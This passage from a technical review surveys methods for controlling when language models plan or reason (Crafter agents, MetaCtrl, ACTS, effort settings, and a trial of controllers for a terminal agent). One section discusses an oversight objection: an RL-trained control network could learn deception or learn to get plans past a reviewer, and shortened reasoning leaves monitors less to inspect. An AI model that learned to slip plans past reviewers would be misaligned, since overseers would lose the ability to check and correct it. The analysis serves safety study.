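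where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans and *k* is a constant.

Suppose a new plan would raise the expected reward by 0.3, its token cost is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *Q* is 0.7. If the agent plans at every step, *f* is 1 and the instability cost is 0.3, so the plan's net value is −0.1. If it plans every fourth step, *f* is 0.25 and the instability cost is 0.075, so the net value is 0.125. The benefit of a new plan also grows as the old one goes out of date. A broad plan, such as looking for iron to the east, remains usable after small surprises, while an exact sequence of moves gives clearer guidance but goes out of date sooner.

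The agent chooses whether to plan without calculating any of these quantities or using a separate controller. The model begins its output either with a marker that opens a plan or with an action. Training maximises the game reward minus a penalty for the tokens in each plan, which is meant to make the choice approximate the formula. Instability needs no separate penalty because it already lowers the game reward.

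Paglieri and colleagues removed the token penalty from their main experiments. In early versions, penalties for invalid actions, long responses and frequent planning often led the agent to stop planning altogether. The main agent therefore learned when to plan from game results alone, much as Search-R1 learned to search without a penalty for searching.

### Fine-tuning, then practice

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data. Llama-3.3-70B generated 1,024 Crafter trajectories. In each, it planned at a fixed interval, chosen at random between 2 and 12 steps. The researchers varied the plans by using 16 instructions, such as to identify the next subgoal or to consider whether important information was missing. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the plans and actions under a single instruction to write a plan if it had none or if the current one was outdated.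 For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same actions with the plans removed.

Because the larger model had planned on a schedule, the smaller model could learn from its examples how to write and follow plans, but very little about when to make a new one. It had to learn that in the second stage, by playing Crafter itself with reinforcement learning. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to copies of the smaller model that had skipped the first stage.

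| Training of the 8B model | Planning | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Fine-tuning only | Model decides | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Model decides | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Both stages | Model decides | 0.387 | 1,714 |

With both stages, the agent that could plan scored 0.387, against 0.298 for the one that could not, but used about twice as many tokens. After reinforcement learning without the examples, the planning agent wrote a great deal and scored lower than the one that never planned. Paglieri and colleagues stress that their 8B agent slightly outscored the 70B model's best result with 85% fewer tokens. But only the 8B model had trained on Crafter, so this comparison is mostly evidence that training on the task helps.

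Paglieri and colleagues tested planning at every step and at fixed intervals only on models they had not trained. Their results therefore establish that a trained agent does better with plans than without them, but not that choosing when to plan works better than a well-chosen fixed interval. After both training stages, the agent's median gap between plans was 14 steps, so an agent trained to plan every 14 steps would have been a useful comparison.

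There is some indirect evidence about timing. In one game, when the agent's health was low, it dropped what it was doing and planned to find food, then wrote a new plan to make better tools once it had recovered. Paglieri and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini, another language model, to judge the plans in 100 games. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans completed within 15 steps from 16% to 20%, and the share replaced for a good reason from 35% to 41%. About two in five plans were still neither completed in time nor replaced for a good reason.

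The researchers also tried bringing back the token penalty, at 0.001 or 0.005 per token. The agents planned less and wrote shorter plans, but their scores barely changed. The researchers attribute this to practised agents absorbing the planning into their weights, so that they no longer need to write it down. If so, some of the advantage in the table may come from having learned with plans rather than from writing them during the game.

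### When people supplied the plans

A plan is ordinary text in the model's input, so a person can write one in the model's place. One person wrote plans for the agent to go east and look for iron, then find a place for a crafting table and a furnace, set them up close together, make an iron pickaxe and collect a diamond. The agent carried out the individual moves and completed the game, which no agent had done on its own. In another game, a person had it fight a skeleton in a cave and then seal itself in with a stone block for the night. The researchers had not seen this behaviour in any training run.

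The agent trained in both stages followed such plans more reliably than the original model or the one with fine-tuning alone. The evidence is thin, because the successful game came after about 20 attempts and the paper gives no success rate for games with human help. The person also contributed knowledge of the game that the agent lacked, so the result tests the agent's ability to follow a good plan rather than make one.

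Written plans also help with oversight, because a person can read or replace a plan before the agent acts on it. An agent that has absorbed its planning into its weights uses fewer tokens but leaves people no plan to check or change, as Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge. A penalty on planning tokens could therefore make an agent more efficient but harder to steer.

### A price on reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, had already trained models with an explicit price on reasoning, for single questions instead of long games. Metareasoning means reasoning about how much to reason. They reward a chain of thought *z* for a question *x* with the correct answer *y* by

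log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*) − *γ* log(length of *z*).

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability of the correct answer, similar to Toolformer's filter for tool results. The last term penalizes length, weighted by *γ*. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from 50 tokens to 100 increases it as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 without reasoning, and *γ* is 0.1. A 100-token chain that raises the probability to 0.80 earns 1.39 − 0.46 = 0.93. A 200-token chain that raises it to 0.85 earns slightly less, 1.45 − 0.53 = 0.92. If the probability without reasoning is already 0.90, a 100-token chain that raises it to 0.95 earns 0.05 − 0.46 = −0.41.

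In each round of training, the model wrote four chains for each question. From those that led to the correct answer, the researchers kept the one with the highest reward, then fine-tuned the original model on the chains selected this way. If the model could not find the answer, they gave it the answer and had it reason backwards. This procedure compares chains only with others for the same question, so the probability without reasoning is the same for all of them and does not affect which one is kept. A chain with a negative reward can still enter the training data if the alternatives were worse. The model learns to prefer short chains where extra length adds little, which is weaker than learning to skip reasoning whenever its value is negative.

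The first version of the paper tested Phi-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The method produced 36–37% fewer tokens than prompting with worked examples and 20–27% fewer than STaR, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct reasoning, regardless of length. The paper's headline figure of 20–37% combines these two comparisons. Average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points higher than with STaR, which is within the margin of error.

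A model could produce such savings by reasoning less about everything. To check for this, De Sabbata and colleagues compared how much the model wrote on easy and hard questions, counting a question as easy if Phi-2 could answer it without reasoning. After their training, Mistral-7B averaged 125 tokens on hard questions and 32 on easy ones, or 74% fewer. When trained with STaR instead, it wrote 34% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones.

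A later version's results on newer Llama models are less consistent. Llama-3.2-3B adjusted the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the question more than it did with STaR, but for Llama-3.1-8B the difference between hard and easy questions was 36% with either method. The larger model learned to write less without becoming more selective. On general-knowledge questions unlike those in training, its accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 40.2% with STaR. The margins of error overlap, but a loss of several points is possible.

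These results all come from older models, which date from 2023 and 2024 apart from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest model that either paper trained had 8 billion parameters. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train their main models to reason at length, and those models may need different amounts of planning. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test agents, and they note that doing so would require adding a penalty for tool use to the reward.

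### Routers and effort settings in late 2026

Commercial products now let users and developers control how much a model thinks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. The router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. It was a much coarser controller than the agent Paglieri and colleagues studied, because it selected a model for a whole response instead of deciding at each step whether to plan.

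As of November 2026, developers make that choice in OpenAI's API by naming a model in each request and, optionally, setting an effort level. OpenAI lists seven possible levels, from "none" to "max", although the range depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five for that model, from "low" to "max", and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none" either. The API settings don't show whether ChatGPT still uses a router, or what kind.

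According to OpenAI, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and reason more about complex ones at every effort level. A separate hard limit caps total output. If the model reaches it while still reasoning, the developer pays for the reasoning and may get no answer, so OpenAI advises leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

Anthropic's Claude models have moved in the same direction. Developers could once give Claude a fixed budget of thinking tokens. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Claude, describes that option as deprecated for Claude Opus 4.6 and unsupported for Opus 4.7. Its replacement, adaptive thinking, lets the model decide when and how much to think. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* claims that this reliably performs better than a fixed budget, but a seller's claim is weaker evidence than a published comparison. In Claude Opus 5.5, adaptive thinking is always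 on, and developers adjust it through five effort levels. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

Claude's effort setting affects its actions as well as its thinking. Anthropic says that at lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when it runs long agent tasks at "low". *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, adds that at low effort Claude tends to ask the user for context instead of spending tokens working something out, while at high effort it gets further through a task before checking in. One setting thus shifts all five of the agent's choices, so a developer who raises it for better reasoning may also get an agent that does more before a person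 sees the result.

Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, warned developers about this when Claude 4.6 appeared. He wrote that the equivalent settings for OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini mainly capped thinking, so "low" meant different things at different companies. Its meaning may also vary between one company's models. Anthropic advises developers to retest the levels on their own tasks when they change models. It reports that for Claude Fable 5.2, most of the gain comes by "high" and improvements above that level are uneven. It also warns that "max" can make Opus 4.7 overthink some tasks. This is consistent with what Paglieri and colleagues found about planning, but it is a developer's advice, published without the underlying measurements.

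OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides describe these settings and what they are meant to do, but not how the models were trained to match their reasoning to a task. Rewards like the one in *Rational Metareasoning* could produce this behaviour, but so could other methods. The guides also do not report how often a model thinks too long about an easy task or too briefly about a hard one.

Developers can also change the effort level partway through a conversation. Anthropic offers this for several of its models, and the documentation of LangChain, a software library for building agents, describes the same option for GPT-6. A program or a separate model could therefore follow an agent's progress and adjust its effort between steps.

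## MetaCtrl: a small model that steers another model's reasoning

A model's effort setting usually determines in advance how hard it will think. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller with 4 billion parameters to keep revising that choice while another model reasons. The reasoner is usually larger, and its weights stay frozen during training. The meta level and the object level of Nelson and Narens's scheme are therefore two separate networks. Wen and colleagues prefer a separate controller to training the reasoner to be brief, which might disrupt its problem-solving and would have to be repeated for every new model.

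### Four actions at a paragraph break

The reasoner writes its first step without interference. After that, the runtime pauses it at the end of each paragraph while the controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far, then picks one of four actions. "Continue" adds nothing. The other three add a fixed sentence to the reasoner's text. "Fast think" calls for only the essential derivation, without repetition. "Skip think" calls for the minimum necessary reasoning and then the answer. "Stop think" states that the reasoning is sufficient and calls for a brief conclusion. The runtime doesn't delete any of the reasoner's existing text.

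In one test problem, six witches at a party each shake hands with ten sorcerers, and nobody shakes hands within their own group. Without a controller, the reasoner quickly found the answer, 60. It then recounted by subtracting the pairs who didn't shake hands from all possible pairs, tried the method on smaller parties, and finished after 2,479 tokens. With MetaCtrl, the controller chose "continue", "skip think" and "stop think", and the reasoner gave the same answer after 409 tokens.

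### The reward and the group comparison

Wen and colleagues trained the controller on 7,500 mathematics problems. Nobody labelled the right action at any point. The controller steered eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a single reward at the end. A wrong answer earned −1, whatever its length. A correct answer earned

1 + 0.5 × *e*, where *e* = (longest − this attempt) / (longest − shortest).

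Length is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote, and "longest" and "shortest" refer only to the correct attempts at that problem. The shortest correct attempt therefore has an *e* of 1 and the longest an *e* of 0. If all the correct attempts are the same length, each has an *e* of 0.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the method that turns these rewards into changes to the controller's weights. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and the result is called the advantage. Take a group of four attempts, with an average reward of 0.71:

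| Attempt | Tokens | *e* | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Wrong | any | none | −1 | −1.71 |

The update makes the controller's choices more likely if they belong to an attempt with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. Every choice in an attempt gets the same advantage, so an unimportant "continue" gets as much credit as a well-timed "stop think". A mask like the one in Search-R1 excludes the reasoner's text from the update.

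If all four attempts are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, the advantages are 0.25, 0.08, −0.08 and −0.25, which differ only because of length. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Wen and colleagues leave out this step. In the table above, the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so the division would change little. In the all-correct group it is 0.19, so the division would make the advantages more than five times as large. Small reductions in length on easy problems would then influence the controller about as much as the difference between right and wrong answers.

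The reward has two odd features. It ignores how much longer one correct attempt is than another, so attempts of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens earn 1.5 and 1.0, just as attempts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens would. It also treats all wrong attempts the same, so the controller has no incentive to give up early on a problem that the reasoner can't solve, although the value of computation would favour stopping.

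Like Wang and colleagues' reward for fewer tool calls, this reward can favour economy over accuracy. Suppose a slow approach is right 80% of the time and earns no bonus, while a quick one is right 65% of the time and earns the full bonus. The slow approach earns 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 on average, and the quick one earns 0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 = 0.625. With these bonuses, the quick approach earns more on average whenever its success rate is more than 0.80 times that of the slow one.

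Wen and colleagues also trained controllers with other rewards, and the results closely match this arithmetic. The table below gives the break-even ratio, which was 0.80 in the example, for each reward. The last two columns are averages over five test sets. Without a controller, the same reasoner averaged 58.0%.

| Correct | Wrong | Efficiency weight | Break-even ratio | Cut in length | Accuracy |
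|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 66% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 59% | 56.1% |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 54% | 62.8% |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 49% | 60.3% |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 32% | 60.7% |

The controller cut more at lower ratios on each of the five test sets. Doubling the efficiency weight made the controller worse than having none. The evidence that the chosen setting is best is much weaker, because its lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems. It scored 56.7% there, against 40.7% and 44.0% for the two settings below it in the table. On the other four sets, those two settings were slightly more accurate on average.

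### Accuracy and length by reasoner

Wen and colleagues trained the controller with one reasoner, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model that learned to reason from the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They then used the same controller, without further training, on four other reasoners. The table shows averages over four test sets: MATH-500, AIME 2024, a set of olympiad problems, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

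| Reasoner | Accuracy without → with MetaCtrl | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% → 59.0% | −47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% → 62.1% | −46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.3% → 54.1% | −54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% → 70.5% | −50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% → 74.1% | −54% |

The reasoning became about half as long in every case. Accuracy rose for four of the reasoners and stayed flat for the 32B one, which gained about a point on three of the sets and lost 3.3 points, or one problem, on AIME. The controller also cut length by 33% to 72% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for the four reasoners tested, and their accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.9 points. The paper's headline figures for the 7B reasoner, a 4.7-point gain in accuracy and a 53.3% cut in length, include results from LiveCodeBench and an additional mathematics contest.

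Cruder ways of shortening the output do worse than MetaCtrl. When a prompt told the 7B reasoner to answer without thinking, its output shrank by 65% and its average accuracy fell to 47.2%. TH2T, which fine-tunes the reasoner to judge difficulty and avoid redundancy, reached 54.5% while shortening the output by 33%. But on Qwen3-14B, ASAG, which uses the reasoner's confidence and internal attention patterns to decide when to stop, matched MetaCtrl's accuracy (74.0% against 74.1%) while shortening the output by half as much.

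The gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings, because they depend on how well the reasoner does alone. Wen and colleagues took most of their comparison figures from two earlier papers and matched those papers' settings, including greedy decoding, in which the reasoner always picks the most probable next token. On MATH-500, the 7B reasoner scored 85.2% without a controller and 88.0% with MetaCtrl. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.6% for the same reasoner without a controller, using 4,339 tokens per problem instead of 2,857. Greedy decoding can trap reasoning models in repetition, and a controller that tells a model to stop repeating itself would then be fixing a problem that a different setting might have avoided.

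The largest gains were on GPQA Diamond, where the 7B reasoner rose from 32.8% to 42.4% and the Llama reasoner from 26.3% to 37.4%. The questions have four options, so the Llama reasoner had been doing barely better than guessing, and some of its gain may come from giving an answer more often. MetaCtrl probably lets these reasoners run on much less compute with little or no loss of accuracy, but showing that it makes them more accurate would require a test against each reasoner's best settings.

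### Learning to leave the reasoner alone

Before training, the controller cut reasoning short too often, and it mostly learned when not to. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it chose "fast think" 86.9% of the time and "continue" 0.6% of the time before training, compared with 7.6% and 77.2% afterward. On the problems used to check progress, accuracy rose during training from about 79% to 87%, while the average length grew from about 1,100 tokens to 1,550.

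MetaCtrl also became selective, choosing "continue" 65.8% of the time on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 77.2% on the hardest, while its use of "stop think" fell from 15.0% to 5.0%. Factors other than difficulty also influenced its choices, since it intervened about twice as often on GPQA as on AIME, averaged over three reasoners.

Large general-purpose models did poorly in the same role with only a prompt and no task-specific training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, lowered the 7B reasoner's average accuracy on five test sets from 58.0% to 55.2%, whereas MetaCtrl raised it to 62.8%. GPT-5.6-Luna cut length by 54% to 78% but reduced accuracy on four of the five sets. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of training on this task.

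Wen and colleagues also varied the controller's design. When it could intervene at transition words within the reasoning, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 71.2%. Intervening every 300 tokens made the reasoning longer on all five test sets. The usual version also pauses at fixed places, so these results suggest that the end of a complete thought is a better place to interrupt than an arbitrary point. Adding a fifth action that told the reasoner to check its work lengthened the reasoning and lowered accuracy. A controller built from a 1.7-billion-parameter model came within about two points of the full version on four of the five test sets but saved less, with savings ranging from 4% on AIME to 41% on an olympiad set.

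### The cost of the second model

Wen and colleagues' token totals include the one short line the controller writes at each pause, but they don't measure the computation and memory it needs to read the reasoning. The researchers therefore timed the whole system. Qwen3-8B took 31.6 seconds per MATH-500 problem by itself and 15.4 seconds with a controller on a second graphics processor (GPU). The user waits about half as long, but total GPU time barely falls because the system uses two GPUs.

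The fairer test ran both models on one GPU. The time per MATH-500 problem was 16.0 seconds, still about half the baseline time. Across three test sets and two reasoners, MetaCtrl on a shared GPU reduced the time by 49.5% to 73.3%. The savings should be greater for larger reasoners because the controller stays the same size, but the largest reasoner Wen and colleagues timed had only 14 billion parameters.

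None of the tests involved tools. Each problem was self-contained text with an answer that a program could check, so MetaCtrl decides only whether to think further and whether to stop, which are two of an agent's five choices. In an agent, a paragraph of apparently redundant checking may come just before a tool call that deletes a file, and skipping it could do far more harm than a wrong answer in a test. The trial of controllers for a terminal agent, described in the next section, is closer to that setting. MetaCtrl also needs to read the reasoner's chain of thought and insert text into it. A developer can do both when running an open model, but usually not when using a commercial API.

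### Strategies, budgets and free-form advice

ACTS, built by Xia and colleagues, also uses a small trained controller and a frozen reasoner, but its controller outputs more. At each paragraph break, it picks one of seven strategies (understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarise or conclude) and writes the opening words of the next step. For example, to make the reasoner check its work, it might write "Wait, let me verify", and the reasoner continues from there. The user sets a budget of thinking tokens, and the controller receives the fraction remaining as input.

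Xia and colleagues first taught the controller by imitation. They divided reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 into steps and had a language model label each step's strategy and extract its opening phrase. They paired the same reasoning with different budgets, so the controller saw some examples that used the whole budget and others that left up to 40% unused. They then trained the controller with GRPO.

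Its reward had to deal with a perverse incentive. If the only penalty is for exceeding the budget, the controller can avoid it by stopping early on questions that the reasoner hasn't solved. Xia and colleagues therefore penalise stopping early with a wrong answer too. Let *b* be the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the reasoner overspent, and *α* the strength of the penalty. The reward is

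1 + *α* × min(*b*, 0) for a correct answer,

−*α* × |*b*| for a wrong one.

With a budget of 4,000 tokens and an *α* of 0.5, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens earns 0.875. A wrong answer earns −0.375 after 1,000 tokens but 0 after 4,000. The controller therefore earns more by using the full budget on an unsolved question than by giving up early.

In Xia and colleagues' tests with the 7B reasoner, ACTS cut length by 37% on AIME and raised accuracy from 51.3% to 60.0%. On MATH-500 it cut length by 57%, but accuracy fell from 92.6% to 85.2%. When Wen and colleagues ran ACTS for comparison, it scored only 36.7% on AIME. They had switched the reasoner to greedy decoding and set a budget of 5,000 tokens, whereas ACTS had used about 8,200 tokens per problem in the original tests. MetaCtrl's lead over ACTS is therefore weak evidence about which controller is better. Wen and colleagues fairly point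 out that a user can't easily know the right budget in advance, but a budget also lets the user decide how many tokens to use, which MetaCtrl does not.

Scoville, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue against limiting a controller to a small set of actions. A hard problem may require logic, arithmetic and a search for exceptions at once, they argue, but such a controller must pick one mode at a time. Their system requires no training and lets the controller write advice in ordinary language. A language model first scores the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information, and the system keeps the four with the highest scores.

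The system then works in rounds. An evaluator reads the reasoning so far, lists missing facts and points to verify, and judges whether the problem is solved. Another component estimates how much of each demand remains. The controller uses the evaluation and these estimates to write instructions for the next piece of reasoning. In one programming problem, a textbook algorithm seemed to fit but broke a constraint in unusual cases. Advice to test such cases could expose this error, unlike an instruction to think faster.

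Scoville and colleagues report that, across three frontier models and six test sets, their system improved accuracy by 21.9% over direct prompting and by 9% over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The comparison with chain-of-thought is more useful because their system also writes out its reasoning. Their result is compatible with the failure of untrained controllers in Wen and colleagues' tests, because there every action other than "continue" pushed the reasoner to finish sooner, while Scoville and colleagues' controller could ask for more work. Their system is mainly a way to get better answers. It needs several model calls in each round, so it would be a poor choice for saving computation on easy problems.

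### Training the reasoner to cooperate

MetaCtrl's reasoner is frozen, so it is not trained to work with the controller. The method works only because the reasoner tends to follow a sentence inserted in the middle of its own text, and nothing in the system forces it to. Developers could instead train the reasoner to work well under outside control.

*Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) examines this with controllers that are scripts, not learned models. One script has the model answer, criticise its answer and revise it. Another has three copies of the model debate before a judge. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and school mathematics problems. Training under a single script made the model depend on that script. The model trained only on debates scored 71.9% in debates but 40.9% when it just had to reason and answer. A model trained under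 a script that assigned roles scored 44.0% at criticising and revising, down from 49.7% before any training.

Training under six scripts in turn reduced this dependence. The simplest mixed version averaged 73.5% on the six scripts, while the best model trained on a single script averaged 71.1%. On new combinations of familiar steps, the figures were 70.3% and 68.3%. On scripts with unfamiliar kinds of steps, the lead over the best single-script model was less than one point, and a version that balanced the steps during training fell about five points behind. Mixed training therefore has a modest advantage over training on a well-chosen script and a large one over training on a poorly chosen script.

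These results come from one small model and only from mathematics, and training under several turns was often unstable. They don't establish that a reasoner would cooperate better with a learned controller such as MetaCtrl. But they suggest that a developer who trains a reasoner to work with one should include several controllers in the training, or the reasoner may do badly when the controller changes. A developer can also attach MetaCtrl to a new reasoner without retraining either model, and training the reasoner would give up that advantage.

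### The objection to a trained control network

*Internal independent review for language model agent*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, is a long-standing criticism of using reinforcement learning for control. It proposes that an agent should call a fresh copy of a language model to review whether each plan would work and whether it might do harm. The post argues that if the agent isn't trained further with reinforcement learning, nothing directly pushes it towards deception or towards goals its developers didn't intend. It concedes that there is indirect pressure, since developers will dislike a review that costs too much or rejects too many plans.

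In the discussion that followed, the author hoped that developers would avoid training a "control network" to do the work of the agent's outer loop. Training it by reinforcement learning would bring back the problem of optimising a goal that nobody had carefully defined. A reader shared the hope but expected developers to do it anyway, because it would make agents more capable. As a compromise, the reader suggested training the network in advance, freezing it before use, and applying the independent review only afterwards. The reviewer's verdicts would then never affect the network's weights, so training could not teach it to get plans past the reviewer.

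MetaCtrl is a very limited control network of this kind, and its experiments support part of the objection. Its reward covers only correct answers and short reasoning. Doubling the efficiency weight produced a controller that lowered average accuracy by eight points compared with no controller. Wen and colleagues could detect the drop because the problems had known answers. In a task without them, such as managing someone's correspondence, a similar mistake in the reward might go unnoticed.

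The reward also does not measure whether the reasoning is sound or easy to follow. A lucky guess after 400 tokens gets a higher reward than a careful derivation of 2,000, and "stop think" marks the reasoning as sufficient whether or not it is. A person or monitor who later checks the chain of thought would have less to read, and the missing part might be where the reasoner would have identified its mistake.

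MetaCtrl's narrow set of actions nevertheless limits the harm it can do. The controller can insert only three fixed sentences, which a developer can read in advance. It can't supply false facts, choose a tool or write the answer. The runtime can record every choice, and switching the controller off restores the original reasoner. The controller's weights also stay fixed in use, as the reader's compromise requires. Even if training had given the controller a badly wrong objective, it could do little more than waste tokens or end the reasoning too soon.

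This protection comes from the actions and the setting, not the training. ACTS lets its controller write its own opening phrases, so a wrong objective can influence the reasoning more. Cognitive Demand Steering avoids reward training for control, but its controller can write anything, including a mistaken solution, and inherits any faults in the underlying language model. Wen and colleagues propose extending MetaCtrl to choose among several reasoners and to call on a stronger model for guidance or correction. Each extension would make the objection more serious. Connecting the reasoner to tools would too, because the reasoner could then act without a check if its reasoning ended too soon.

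## A placebo-controlled test of controllers for a terminal agent

Unlike the reasoners that MetaCtrl steers, a terminal agent also acts on a computer, typing commands and reading their output to do tasks such as repairing a program or compressing a file. Most of its cost comes from repeated calls to a large model, so a cheap controller could save money by ending hopeless attempts early and sparing the agent unnecessary work. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tested several controllers that had not been trained for this role. One of them, Jev, was the best at judging whether the agent had finished its task, but using it raised the agent's cost by 19% without making the agent more successful.

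### A model that returns probabilities

TypeSafe, a startup, released Jev in September 2026. Jev is a model that doesn't generate text. A developer gives it text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) gives the example of a blog whose software acts on a comment when the probability that it is spam exceeds 0.8.

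AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes several types of question, including Choice questions, where the model selects among named options, and Noul questions, where it estimates the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe trains Jev by reinforcement learning and aims to make it well calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. According to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*, Jev can help agents decide which tool to call next and whether to retry a task, and it costs $0.042 per million input tokens. In Vats's trial, each decision took about half a second and cost about $0.00008.

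### When the runtime consults the controller

The reasoner in the trial was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had two tools. One ran a command, and the other declared the task finished. The runtime consulted the controller when any of these four triggers occurred:

- At least two commands in a row had failed.
- The agent had issued the same command twice in its last five, or received the same output twice in its last three.
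- The agent had asked to finish.
- The agent had reached a checkpoint, which came every ten steps.

When the agent asked to finish, the controller could accept or tell it to verify its work. At the other triggers, the controller could choose "continue", "investigate", "recover" or "abandon". "Investigate" told the agent to gather facts before making more changes, and "recover" told it to work out why its approach was failing and try another. As in MetaCtrl, these messages were fixed sentences, and the runtime marked them as advisory. "Abandon" ended the attempt as a failure.

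The controller received a summary of the attempt instead of the whole trajectory. The summary contained the task, the last five commands with the ends of their outputs, counts of failures and repetitions, and the number of steps taken and money spent so far. It did not include the tests used to grade the work.

Four guards in the runtime overrode every controller:

- Hard limits ended any attempt that reached 60 steps or $1.00, or that exceeded limits on tokens or time.
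- The controller could abandon an attempt only after 40% of the steps, and only if the agent had failed three times in a row or had triggered the repetition check twice. Otherwise the runtime changed "abandon" to "recover".
- After two requests to verify, the runtime accepted the agent's next finish request, so a controller could not keep it checking forever.
- If the controller gave no answer in time, or a malformed one, the runtime let the agent continue or finish.

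### Five versions of one agent

Vats compared five versions of the agent that differed only in the controller. In the first, the runtime recorded the triggers but consulted nothing. The second used fixed rules, such as asking for verification unless the agent had run something that looked like a check since its last edit. The third sent the questions to a small language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, and the fourth sent them to Jev.

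The fifth version was a placebo that made random choices at the same triggers, in the same proportions as Jev had in earlier development runs. For example, it asked for verification at about 35% of finish requests, whatever the state of the work. Any interruption might make an agent more careful or more long-winded, so comparing Jev with the placebo can indicate whether Jev's judgment adds anything to the effect of interrupting.

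The tasks came from version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), released in May with corrections to 28 of its 89 tasks. Some of the 28 had been impossible to grade fairly. In one, the instructions specified one database language but the tests required another. Vats first ran the agent twice on a sample of tasks without a controller. He set aside eight tasks for development and held out 21 for the experiment. The agent had solved 14 of these 21 on both attempts, three on one and four on neither. Each version of the agent then attempted each held-out task three times, for 315 runs in total. Vats had specified the main comparisons in advance and tuned nothing on the development tasks.

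### Higher cost at the same pass rate

The cost ratios below compare each version with the agent that had no controller. Vats calculated a ratio for each task and took the geometric mean, so cheap and expensive tasks count equally. For example, a doubling on one task and a halving on another average to a ratio of 1. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Controller | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost ratio | Steps | Verification messages per attempt |
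|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | 1 | 13.3 | none |
| Rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 1.24 (1.12–1.38) | 15.6 | 0.92 |
| Small language model | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.47 (1.16–1.86) | 17.8 | 1.30 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 1.19 (1.02–1.36) | 16.0 | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.98 (0.78–1.16) | 13.2 | 0.33 |

Jev, the rules and the small language model all raised the cost, while the placebo had no detectable effect on it. Costs rose with Jev on 15 of the 21 tasks, and leaving out any one task keeps the cost ratio between 1.16 and 1.25. Jev's own fees were 0.11% of the spending, so nearly all the extra cost came from additional work by the reasoner.

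Verification accounts for part of that work. Jev added $0.029 to the cost of the average attempt, of which $0.011 came after the first verification message. The rest came from longer attempts in general. In 30 of its 92 decisions at the other triggers, Jev sent the agent instructions to investigate or recover. These may have lengthened the attempts, but the trial can't separate their effect from others.

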